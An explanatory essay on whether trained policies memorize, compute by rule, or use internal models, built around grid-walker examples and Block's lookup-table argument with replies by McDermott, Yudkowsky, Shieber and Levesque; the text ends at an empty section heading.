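# Where memorization ends and internal modeling begins in trained policies

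## The question, and three policies that behave alike

In research on artificial intelligence, a policy is anything that takes what it has observed so far, and possibly a goal, and returns an action or an output. Thermostats, chess programs and language models are all policies in this sense. The word comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, but it is useful outside that field because it leaves open what goes on inside the system. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay on when behaviour reveals inner organisation, uses "policy" because the thing it describes may or may not be an agent.

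A policy can get its task right in different ways. It may have stored what to do in each case. It may compute the answer by a rule that covers many cases. Or it may carry an inner structure that mirrors the task, as a street map mirrors a town, and use that structure to work out what to do. It is unclear whether a principled line separates storing, computing and modeling, though people argue as if one did. Finding out which of the three a trained policy does is a further problem, because no programmer can explain it.

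### Three ways to cross a grid

A walker stands on one square of an open n by n grid. It receives its own position and a goal square, and has to reach the goal by stepping left, right, up or down.

Policy A is a lookup table, a program that keeps a separate entry for each input it answers, so we can trace each answer to its entry. There are n² positions and n² goals, so there are n⁴ pairs, and storing one of four moves for each pair takes 2 bits. For n = 10, the table has 10,000 entries and takes 20,000 bits, about a page of text. For n = 1,000, it takes 2×10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes. A table also needs a default action for inputs that have no entry, and A's default is to stand still.

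Policy B follows a fixed rule. It steps towards the goal's column until it reaches it, then steps up or down towards the goal. The rule takes fewer than a hundred characters of code (under 800 bits), and the same code works on a grid of any size.

Policy C stores a map with one bit per square, marking it free or blocked. To choose a move, it searches the map outward from the walker's square, one step at a time, until it reaches the goal, then makes the first move of the shortest path it has found. The map takes 100 bits for n = 10 and a million for n = 1,000, and C must also store the code for the search.

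On an open grid there are usually many shortest paths. From column 2, row 3 to column 7, row 5, the walker needs five steps right and two up, in any order, so there are 21 shortest paths. If C breaks ties by preferring a horizontal step, it makes the same move as B on every square, because a horizontal step towards the goal lies on some shortest path whenever the columns differ. If A's table is a copy of B's moves, the three policies agree on all n⁴ inputs, and watching the walker on the open grid can't distinguish them.

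*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence, distinguishes the agent function from the agent program. The agent function maps everything the agent has perceived to an action, and an outsider could in principle tabulate it by trying every input. The agent program is whatever runs inside the agent to produce those actions. A, B and C are different agent programs that implement the same agent function.

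### A bigger grid, and a wall

Add an eleventh row and an eleventh column. There are now 14,641 pairs of position and goal, and A has entries for 10,000 of them. On the other 4,641 it stands still. B carries on without a change. This is the boundary between storing and computing: an entry answers one input, while a rule also answers inputs that nobody listed. Russell and Norvig give a homelier case. Engineers and schoolchildren used to look up square roots in long printed tables, and a five-line program on a calculator has replaced them. (C, incidentally, does worse than B here. Somebody has to add the 21 new squares to its map before it can plan a path to them.)

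The grid is ten by ten again, now with a wall in column 5 that runs from row 1 to row 9 and leaves a gap at row 10. The walker starts at column 2, row 3, and its goal is at column 8, row 3. B takes two steps right, meets the wall and keeps trying to move right forever. A does the same, since its entries are copies of B's moves. A doesn't use its default action because it has an entry for every pair of position and goal, but the move stored for this pair is now wrong. Of the 8,190 possible journeys between two free squares, A and B now fail on 3,681.

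C also fails if its map doesn't show the wall. But changing nine bits on the map from free to blocked makes the same search return a 20-step route that goes up to the gap, through it and back down. The same change corrects all the other routes.

Repairing A takes much more work. Each of the nine squares on either side of the wall has a wrong entry for every goal on the far side and for the gap itself, which comes to 828 entries. A wall of the same shape on a grid of a thousand by a thousand would make about a billion entries wrong, compared with 999 bits on C's map. The textbook illustrates this contrast with a taxi in the rain. A program that chooses its actions from explicit knowledge needs only a new estimate of how well its brakes work to adjust every manoeuvre that depends on braking, whereas someone would have to rewrite many rules in a program made of fixed reactions.

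There is a second boundary, between computing and modeling. B's rule works because the grid is open, but no part of B represents the grid's layout. C has such a part and uses it to choose actions. When the layout changes, a matching change in that one part is enough to adjust all the behaviour that depends on it. An internal model is a part of a policy that the policy uses and whose states and changes mirror those of the task.

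*When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on much the same problem. An agent starts each day in a corner of a grid and has to find food, sensing only the squares next to it, while some of the barriers move overnight. An agent that always steps nearer to the food soon gets stuck in dead ends. Agents that built a map from memory, and planned again whenever a path failed, did far better as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. In some settings they reached the food in less than a twentieth of the steps that simpler agents took. They kept this advantage only while the barriers did not move too much and the agent's estimate of its own position did not drift too far.

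The wall defeats B's rule, but other simple rules can pass the test. With a sensor for walls and one more instruction, "if the way is blocked, step up", B completes all 3,681 failed journeys without a map, though it fails again if the gap is moved to row 1. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives another example: in a maze without loops, keeping to the left-hand wall always leads to the exit, and nobody would say that policy does much internal modeling. A table could also pass if it had a separate entry for every possible layout of walls. On the ten-by-ten grid that would take more than 10³⁴ entries, which is a strong practical objection but not yet an objection in principle.

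### Description length

A's table is much larger than B's rule, and description length measures the difference exactly. The description length of a program is the number of bits it takes to write the program down, including its data. For the ten-by-ten grid, A's is a little over 20,000 bits and B's is under 800. The length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour is called the Kolmogorov complexity of that behaviour. A, B and C behave identically on the open grid, so the complexity is the same for all three, and B shows that it is below 800 bits. (A different programming language changes the figure by no more than a fixed amount.) No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings of symbols in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That short program would itself be a description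 of the string, far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a shorter program for a behaviour lowers the known upper limit on its complexity, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists.

### Policies that nobody wrote

We know how A, B and C work because someone wrote them. It is harder to tell how a trained policy works. *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search*, a textbook chapter on ways to represent a policy, puts lookup tables next to parametric functions, where a designer fixes the general form and an algorithm searches for the best parameter values. A neural network is a parametric function made up of a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic steps, whose results depend on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs on a set of examples come closer to the right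 ones or, in reinforcement learning, so that the actions earn more reward. This procedure doesn't require the network to store entries, follow a rule or build a map. The weights could in principle implement any of these, or a mixture, and they aren't labeled to show which.

Suppose someone trains a network on 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs from the ten-by-ten grid and then tests it on the other 4,000. Researchers use "generalization" to mean correct answers on inputs outside the training data. A table with only the 6,000 entries would stand still on the rest, so a network that gets them right is not working like that table. But B and C would both get them right, so we can't tell from a good score which of the two the network resembles.

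Changing the world itself is a harsher test. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained in and those it now meets. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) traces such shifts to five sources: where an episode starts, what the policy observes, how its choices turn into executed actions, what follows from an action, and what earns a reward. The wall changes what follows from an action, because a step right from column 4 used to lead to column 5 and now leaves the walker where it is. Now suppose that every "left" moves the walker right and every "right" moves it left. This is the same kind of change, but C walks to the edge of the grid and stays there, even though its map is perfectly accurate. C copes with the shifts that its map can express. The evidence that Wibowo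 and colleagues examined from experiments and benchmarks is consistent with this. The best learning method depended on which component had changed, and they conclude that strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness under others.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a network trained on box-pushing puzzles forms a new route when a wall appears mid-episode.

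There is no agreement on which of the three descriptions fits language models. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a large language model (LLM) succeeds at a task exactly when its training data contains tasks that are similar enough. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. The theory's test case is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. The term "lookup table" is used more loosely here than for policy A, since nobody can point to the entry behind an answer. The theory also depends heavily on what counts as "similar enough", because under a rule like B's, every pair of squares on the grid is similar to every other.

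A March 2026 post, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, describes a language model as a vast collection of short computations, or circuits, each suited to some inputs and able to pass results to the others. Such a model would both store and compute, since the entries in its table would be small rules. The post suggests this as a reason the models of early 2026 were so capable yet showed so little sign of single-mindedly pursuing goals, and speculates that safety training might weaken bad circuits one by one. It also notes that long written-out reasoning complicates this picture because it chains many circuits together. One commenter argued that if shallow circuits can add up to reasoning, the behaviour of the whole may differ in kind from that of its parts.

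### Why the answer matters

Nobody can test a policy on every input it will meet, so using one means predicting what it will do in untested situations. In those situations, a table falls back on its default action or on an entry that may be out of date, a rule keeps applying whether or not it is right, and a policy with a model does well as long as the model is accurate. Other arguments start from good behaviour and infer what must be inside the policy. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) treat an agent as a map from histories and goals to actions. They prove that if the map achieves a varied enough set of multi-step goals with a bounded failure rate, it determines an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. Agent theorists would like a similar inference from agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure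 problem* explains why: behaviour alone would then put a bound on how agentic a system is and, if agents are the more dangerous kind of system, tell us something about the danger. But the proof by Richens and colleagues derives the model from the mapping between inputs and actions, whatever the architecture. It must therefore give the same result for any two policies with the same mapping, and a big enough lookup table would satisfy it as well as a policy like C.

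## Block's argument that identical behaviour can hide different processes

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses the example of a lookup table that never gives a bad answer to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically in every actual and possible situation and yet only one of them be intelligent. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

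### The definition Block attacks

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. As a definition of intelligence, this depends too much on the judge. A harsh judge might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style, and a gullible one might accept a trivial program. Block illustrates gullibility with ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking keywords out of whatever the user typed. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

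Block first improves the behavioural definition of intelligence that he goes on to attack. He removes the judge and assumes, for the sake of argument, that someone could specify in purely behavioural terms which replies are "sensible". He also requires a capacity to reply sensibly, rather than the disposition that earlier versions required, because a paralysed person, or one who has decided to act stupid, isn't disposed to answer well but still has the capacity. He calls this the neo-Turing Test conception, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

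This version is hard to refute with the usual objection to behaviourism. Critics had pointed out that a perfect actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any, so no behaviour guarantees pain. It is much harder to imagine an unintelligent thing that perfectly pretends to be intelligent, because pretending that well would seem to require intelligence. Block offers his machine as an example of such a thing.

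### The string-searching machine

Block imagines listing every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is very long but finite. A large and clever team keeps only the strings that read as conversations in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make those replies convincing, the team imagines a specific person giving them, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The team then records the chosen strings on tape.

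An interrogator types sentence A. The machine finds the strings on its tape that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types that string's fourth sentence. The machine can't run out of replies within the hour, because the tape holds every sensible conversation, including at least one that continues from what the interrogator just typed. It is like the grid walker's policy A with no entries missing, so it never needs a default action.

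Block also describes a variant that searches a tree. For each opening remark, the team writes one sensible reply, then one reply to each thing the interrogator could say next, and so on. Conversations that start the same way share a branch, which avoids a lot of duplication. The machine answers by following the branch that matches the conversation so far.

The argument then runs:

1. On the neo-Turing Test conception, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks is intelligent.
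2. The string-searching machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent. It "has the intelligence of a toaster", in Block's words.
4. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside.

No one could build a table that big, but Block needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His argument therefore depends mostly on the judgment that the machine isn't intelligent, which he bases on how it works.

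Block thinks the argument extends to a robot that acts as a person would in every situation. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like movie cameras and send their brains a series of black-and-white dot pictures. Nobody would call them unintelligent for that reason. But only finitely many sequences of such pictures are possible in a given time, so a team could in principle list them all and record a response to each.

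Adam Pautz and Daniel Stoljar's *Introduction* to a book of essays on Block's philosophy calls the example a decisive refutation of the Turing-test definition. Block later turned it against a wider class of theories, those on which two subjects with identical dispositions to behave must be psychologically identical. He claims that intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced, whereas some properties depend only on what a thing does. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a textbook chapter by the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, gives the example of an amplifier, which is anything that turns inputs into correspondingly bigger outputs, however it does so. "Reaches the goal square" is another such property, and A, B and C all had it on the open grid.

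### Radios, grandmasters and "richness"

Block says that all the intelligence his string-searching machine exhibits is that of its programmers. He doesn't think this is true of every machine that intelligent people design. If engineers build in general principles of learning and problem solving, the machine's later successes are its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. But when the string-searcher makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that very pun as a reply in that conversation.

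Like Block's machine, a two-way radio conveys somebody else's intelligence, since it gives sensible replies whenever there is a sensible person at the other end. But that person has to hear the question, so the radio has no capacity to reply by itself. Block's programmers finished their work before the interrogator sat down, so his machine can reply without them. It is therefore a counterexample to the definition, unlike the radio.

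Another objection is that Block changes the meaning of "intelligent", because people judge intelligence by what someone can do and he adds a condition about internal processes. Block answers with an example in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Anyone who learns of this method stops taking the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence, without having to redefine "intelligent".

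The story shows that a performance can mislead. But Jones is more like the radio than the string-searcher, because he has no moves to play if either grandmaster leaves. The story therefore gives less support to the harder claim that a self-contained capacity can mislead.

Block thinks the string-searcher is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary sort and lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, not because it echoes other people. In a footnote, he says the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and admits that he wishes he could say more. But he thinks he can refute a definition of intelligence without offering a better one, just as anyone could reject a definition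 of life that implied paper clips were alive. That is a fair point about definitions, but it doesn't help much with a trained policy whose processing is neither as simple as a string search nor obviously rich.

Block isn't sure what he would say if human beings turned out to be string-searchers. He compares the question to asking atheists what they would think if they turned out to be divine. They would have to grant that there is a God in that case, but that doesn't commit them to believing in one now.

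### Whether behaviour gives the machine away

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than to the nature of its processes. If he is right, the example supports a version of behaviourism, and internal processes could be chaotic without this mattering to psychology.

Block's description rules out silly replies within the hour, but the machine could still be detected in other ways. Its tape was made before the conversation, so it can't discuss that morning's news. It has no entries for anything after the hour. And if two interrogators type the same remarks to the tree version, they get the same replies, word for word. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), notes that Block's argument needs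 both a fixed time limit and judges who can't compare notes.

Block argues that the string-searcher's ignorance of recent news and its time limit don't show that it lacks intelligence. A castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years can still be intelligent, and no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A critic may reply that a person with unlimited life and memory could go on forever, whereas a string-searcher couldn't. Block agrees, but says that to describe such a person, the critic has to separate memory from motivation and both from the mechanisms of language, which a behaviourist isn't entitled to talk about. Word-for-word repetition doesn't prove much either because, as McDermott observes, any program will repeat itself if someone resets it to its starting state.

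These replies defend the argument, but they also show how unusual Block's machine is. Real tables have gaps, and behaviour exposes them, as the eleventh row and column exposed policy A. Block's table has no gaps because the team filled in every input in advance. Behaviour can't reveal how a policy works when it is right across the whole range anyone can test.

### Who filled the table

A table that replies sensibly to everything is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how such a giant lookup table, or GLUT, came to exist. His post is about whether the table is conscious, which is a different question from Block's, but the reasoning carries over. He gives multiplication as an example. A program that needs products of numbers from 1 to 100 can multiply each time or fetch the answer from a table of 10,000 entries that somebody computed earlier.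 If someone filled that table with random numbers from 1 to 10,000, the chance of getting every entry right would be one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, so a correct table is good evidence that something did the multiplication.

For a table that talks like a person, the obvious source is a computational description of a human brain, run beforehand on every possible input. In that case, Yudkowsky argues, the table talks about consciousness because of a conscious process, much as a cellphone does because of whoever is on the line. A philosopher might say instead that someone drew the table from an enormous bin of random ones. If the person had a method for finding a humanlike table, then that method is the source. If it was pure chance, Yudkowsky concedes that the table isn't conscious. (Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, has made a related conjecture about the causal history of anything that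 behaves like an agent.)

Block can accept nearly all of this, since he says himself that the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. Yudkowsky's point mostly counters a stronger conclusion that people might draw from the example, that intelligent behaviour could easily arise with no intelligence anywhere behind it. His point is less useful for predicting what a policy will do next. For example, if one copy of policy A's table came from B's moves and another came from coin tosses that happened to agree, adding the wall to the grid would make the same 828 entries wrong in both.

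McDermott looks more closely at where the table comes from, and in particular at the difference between a radio and a recording. In his first case, an actor answers the judge live as Aunt Bertha, so the judge is plainly talking to a person. In the next, a separate actor records a reply to each remark the judge could make next, and the judge hears the one that fits. The actors then work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree before the judge arrives. McDermott sees no point in this series, even a fuzzy one, at which the judge stops communicating with actors. He concludes that a table made by people enacting conversations is not a legitimate candidate for the test, and that Block needs to provide another way of making one.

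### Turning a program into a table

McDermott gives another way to produce Block's table. He assumes that a computational model of a person is possible, at least for everything except conscious experience. If it isn't, he says, no program would ever pass the test properly and there is little to discuss. He then proves that a series of automatic changes, each of which preserves the program's behaviour, turns such a model into the table.

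For example, a very small program takes two numbers, each either 1 or 2, and prints the running total after each one.

```
total = 0
twice:
    read n
    total = total + n
    print total
```

McDermott's model of Aunt Bertha has the same structure as the small program. It reads a remark, computes a reply from a knowledge base, updates the knowledge base and repeats. In the small program, `total` corresponds to the knowledge base.

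McDermott starts the conversion by limiting the loop with a countdown of the time left. Each round subtracts at least the time it takes to type the remark and the reply, so the number of rounds is finite. (The small program already stops after two.) He then unrolls the loop, replacing the instruction to repeat with another copy of the loop's contents. Compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run, often do this to make code faster.

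McDermott calls the step after that input anticipation. After each "read", the program gets a separate branch for every input that could arrive, so that inside a branch the input is a fixed value. The knowledge base is fixed there as well. This allows partial evaluation: the converter carries out the work of that branch now and leaves behind only an instruction to print the result. If the original would have drawn a random number at that point, the converter draws it in advance. One pass over the small program gives:

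```
read n1
if n1 = 1:  print 1;  read n2;  print 1 + n2
if n1 = 2:  print 2;  read n2;  print 2 + n2
```

The converter repeats the process inside each branch until no time remains. What is left is a nest of "if" tests. Two tidying steps flatten it. The converter gives the input in each branch its own name, so that tests elsewhere in the program can refer to it (let-elimination), and then it moves the inner tests out to the top level, adding the outer conditions to each (if-raising). The small program ends up as six entries:

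| Numbers typed so far | Print |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1 | 3 |
| 2, 2 | 4 |

Aunt Bertha's table has the same form, with the judge's remarks so far on the left and her next reply on the right. Her knowledge base starts with the fact that her husband's name is Herb. The converter writes "Herb" into each of the vast number of branches where the judge asks for the name. Once it has finished every branch, the table produces her replies without the knowledge base.

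McDermott asks at what point the intelligent program stopped being intelligent, since its abilities within the hour never changed. He finds no plausible point and concludes that the table has whatever mental states the model had. He also explains why people feel otherwise. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare the machine to someone who can give square roots only by looking them up, and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that this puts a person in the place of the small part that does the fetching, when the person should be compared to the whole table.

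### Where the computing stops

The small program stops adding at partial evaluation. Unrolling the loop and anticipating the inputs leave every addition in place, and flattening only rearranges the tests. After one pass of partial evaluation, the program stores its two possible answers to the first number but still computes its four possible answers to the second. After the next pass, it stores all six. Each answer therefore switches at a definite point from being computed after the input to being computed before it. The program as a whole passes through stages in which it stores some answers and computes others, and a large program has an enormous number of these stages.

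McDermott is right that no single step changes the whole program's kind, but the first and last programs can still differ in kind. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet after enough grains are gone there is no heap. A gradual boundary can still separate the clear cases on either side, and here the change can even be counted, since the program computes six of its answers, then four, then none. Ordinary software falls between the extremes. A compiler will usually replace 60 × 60 × 24 with the stored value 86,400, and nobody would call the resulting program a lookup table.

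The small program and its table also differ in how much editing a change requires. To start the total at 5, a programmer alters one number in the program but all six entries in the table.

None of this settles whether a system that no longer computes its answers also lacks intelligence. Anyone who thinks it does must explain why it matters that the work happens after the question rather than before it. McDermott considers the objection that the table has only dispositions to behave, where the model had real thoughts. He answers that, because the number of possible conversations is finite, each of Aunt Bertha's beliefs could be written out as an immense but finite list of such dispositions. That reply will satisfy people who already think a belief is nothing more than what it leads someone to say, but Block does not hold that view.

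Partial evaluation raises a different problem for McDermott. He calls his transformations "perfectly mindless", which matters because he has ruled out tables made by people enacting conversations. But to find out what Aunt Bertha would say to a remark, and what she would believe afterwards, the converter has to work through the model's reaction, and it has to do this for every possible conversation. If the model has mental states when it runs, it is hard to see why it wouldn't have them during the conversion. Yudkowsky says as much about his own version, in which filling the table creates an unimaginable number of human beings. The model would then be like the actors who recorded their replies ahead of time, and McDermott's argument about delay would count against his own table. He could reply that simplifying a program isn't the same as running it, but that distinction may matter little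 for a program as complicated as a person.

### Which processes count

Despite these disagreements, the conversion clearly demonstrates the part of Block's argument that matters most for trained policies. The small program and its table give the same output for every input they can receive, but only the program adds. An observer therefore could not tell which is which by testing their answers.

It is much less clear which processes should count as intelligent, or even how to classify them. Block doesn't require intelligent processes to resemble ours. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked on different principles. Psychologism commits him only to the claim that at least one kind of processing doesn't count as intelligent.

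The tree version shows that a description of a machine may reveal little about its processing. McDermott points out that any computer that runs for a limited time can be drawn as a tree of states, with a branch for each course the conversation might take. A state in that tree could be just a place in a list, a set of logical formulas about Aunt Bertha's husband and the weather, or the weights of a neural network that change as the conversation goes on. The drawing is the same in each case, but the machines differ in how they get from one state to the next.

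Block's other examples make the sorting even harder. He imagines a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, including the particles in your typing fingers. It could control a robot that behaves exactly as you would. Other versions simulate your neurons or your psychological mechanisms. Block thinks all of these are arguably unintelligent, because the machine manipulates descriptions of your thinking and doesn't think, though he admits his case is incomplete. He ends up doubting that the unintelligent machines that could pass the test share any interesting kind of processing.

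The particle simulator contains a detailed structure that mirrors a person and uses it to produce every reply, so by the definition used for the grid walker it has an internal model, as policy C does. Block's line between intelligent and unintelligent processing can't also separate storing from modeling, because he puts the lookup table, a pure case of storing, on the same side as the simulator, a pure case of modeling. According to Pautz and Stoljar, his positive view is that being intelligent means having some particular computational property, and that empirical research has to identify which one.

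## Program size as the dividing line

Block's particle simulator and his string-searcher differ measurably in how much they must grow to handle longer conversations. Block points out that a simulator that can run for an hour may be able to run for a year or a decade with the same apparatus, because it keeps solving the same equations. The string-searcher's tape gets longer with every remark a conversation might contain. Program size might therefore separate storing from computing and modeling, which Block's "richness" could not do. It is also easy to apply to trained policies, since we know how many bits a network's weights take up even when we don't know what they do.

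### How many answers fit

A lookup table could produce any finite set of right answers, so right answers alone can't show that a black box mapping bit strings to bit strings follows a rule. Knowing the length of the program inside helps, even if we can't read it. A table must hold something for each input we test, so it grows with the number of tests, while a rule stays the same length. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, an essay on the agent structure problem, works out how many right answers the box must give before a table would no longer fit in a program of that length.

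The essay counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and its output, and searches through them for a match. The strings may be very long, so the table can hold a short codeword for each, with a separate decoder to turn codewords back into strings. After n tests the table has 2n cells, n for the inputs and n for the outputs. If string number i fills cᵢ of the cells and its codeword is lᵢ bits long, the length of the table in bits is

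L = c₁l₁ + c₂l₂ + c₃l₃ + …

The codewords can't all be short. The program has to tell where one ends and the next begins, which is possible only if

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + 2^(−l₃) + … ≤ 1

This condition, the Kraft–McMillan inequality, gives the codewords a fixed total to share. A one-bit codeword uses half of it, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and a ten-bit codeword about a thousandth. L is smallest when lᵢ = log₂(2n/cᵢ), which gives shorter codewords to strings that fill more cells. If all 2n strings are different, every cᵢ is 1, every codeword takes log₂(2n) bits, and the whole table takes 2n·log₂(2n) bits.

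Suppose the box seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever it receives, and its program is 10,000 bits long. We choose inputs that don't already end in a thousand zeros, so that no output is also an input. A table for 501 of them takes at least 9,989 bits, and a table for 502 takes at least 10,011, so if the box gives the correct output for 502 inputs, it can't be a table. A real table would exceed 10,000 bits with fewer inputs, because these minimums don't include the code for decoding and searching the table. This doesn't prove that the box adds a thousand zeros to everything, since it might compute some other function that agrees on those 502.

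Policy A from the grid is a plain lookup table, but the bound fails to classify it as one. A answers 10,000 inputs, and if it copies B's moves, the formula gives about 168,000 bits for the smallest possible table. A takes only 20,000 bits, so the bound implies that it isn't a lookup table.

This is because A doesn't store its inputs. It holds a list of moves in a fixed order and uses the position and the goal to work out how far down the list to look. The inputs account for about 143,000 of the 168,000 bits. A table without them stores only its answers, which here can be compressed to about 15,000 bits at the least because nine in ten of B's moves are left or right. B is under 800 bits, which is too small for either kind of table. For the box that adds zeros, leaving out the inputs doubles the number of tests needed to about 1,000.

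Commenters on the essay raised harder cases. A program might divide x by N, keep only the remainder (x mod N) and look that up. To compute (x mod 10)², for example, it needs ten stored squares to be right for every whole number. The essay's author classes such a program as computing, because the input 43 has no entry of its own and shares one with 3, 13, 23 and so on. In A's list, by contrast, every pair of position and goal has its own entry. On this view, the distinction depends on whether the step before the lookup merges inputs or only renames them.

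Hashing makes this harder to apply. A hash function maps an input of any length to a slot number in a fixed range, so inputs can share a slot for reasons unrelated to the task. A program that hashes its input and keeps no record of which inputs it was built for will return an answer for any input. One commenter suggested counting only the distinct outputs, and the author agreed that this is the right count if the goal is to exclude tables from every part of a program. The grid has only four distinct outputs, so that count could never exclude anything there.

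Another commenter described a program that can check answers but not find them, so it tries every possible answer in turn. The program is short and stores no table entries, so it counts as computing, however clumsy it is. A third commenter objected that "calculating a function" is only a very good way of compressing its table. The author grants that two programs that agree on every conceivable input differ in no interesting way. But if there are more possible inputs than a program has room for, a table must give wrong outputs for some of them, and knowing this in advance is useful.

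### Tables too big to build

The storage needed to memorize conversations grows very quickly with their length. Block quotes the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense (a figure Block picks "utterly arbitrarily") and an hour's test uses a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings to consider for the tape, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

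Block also suggests ways to shrink the machine, though his argument doesn't depend on them. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine needn't outperform people, who misread sentences, get bored and complain about the test, so a small set of trees and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people. Physics might even allow infinitely divisible matter, so the tape could fit inside a head. He admits that the tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence".

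In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculates how long a machine could pass a Turing test by memorization alone. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which makes 16.7 bits a second. Every extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store 6.9 billion light years in radius, with one bit in every cube whose sides are a Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres), would be enough for 36.6 seconds of conversation. Making the radius ten times larger would add 0.6 seconds.

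Signals from the far side of such a store would take billions of years to arrive, and a store small enough to answer in time could hold only enough for about 27 seconds of conversation. According to some work in quantum gravity, the information a region can hold is limited by its surface area rather than its volume, which lowers the figure to about 18 seconds. A sphere a mile in radius that held a terabit in every cubic centimetre would hold enough for 5.6 seconds. Shieber concludes that memorizing machines are no objection to the Turing test. Block could reply that a definition of intelligence has to hold for merely possible machines too. But someone who is free to say anything to an actual machine can rule out that it is Block's after a minute of sensible conversation.

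Tables for arithmetic grow just as badly. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) uses addition to answer the philosopher John Searle, who imagined following a rulebook to give perfect replies in Chinese without understanding a word. In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on, then copies out the total printed there. A list fits on one page, but the book has 10²⁰⁰ entries. An abridged edition with 10²⁰ entries, about the limit of what anyone could store in 2009, would contain a randomly chosen list with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

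Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and procedures for using it to add longer numbers. The reader adds up the rightmost column, writes down the last digit, carries the rest to the next column, and repeats these steps moving left. Levesque says that a person who memorizes Book B has learned to add.

Book B also contains a table, so having one can't be decisive. Levesque describes two intermediate cases, Books C and D. Book D uses a hundred-by-hundred table to add two columns at a time. Book C comes with a device that stores all 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers, and the person uses it to add each number on the list to a running total. Levesque counts both methods as addition, in base 100 for Book D and base ten billion for Book C. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a single query to the same device would give the answer, and he says that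 a person who did this wouldn't know how to add. Unlike Book A, Books B, C and D all give a procedure that a little more text would extend to lists of any length.

Levesque then claims that there is no feasible way to get the sums without adding. If looking up the whole answer is impossible, the person has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and he thinks any procedure that does this for every list deserves to be called addition. He compares this to a multiplication method from 1962 that is quite unlike the one taught in schools but is still multiplication. His claim is partly a decision about how to use the word "addition". The argument rules out storing the answers, but it leaves open which rule the person follows and whether any part of that rule represents numbers.

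Levesque's abridged edition suggests that testing a network on inputs drawn at random after training is better than counting its right answers. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6×10¹³ bits. By the formula in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, it would have to answer about 200 billion inputs correctly before we could exclude a table. But a table with 200 billion entries would cover fewer than one in 10⁸⁸ of the pairs of fifty-digit numbers. If the network correctly adds a few such pairs drawn this way, it can't be looking up whole sums, though it may still be looking up pieces of them, as in Book D.

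### How fast a program has to grow

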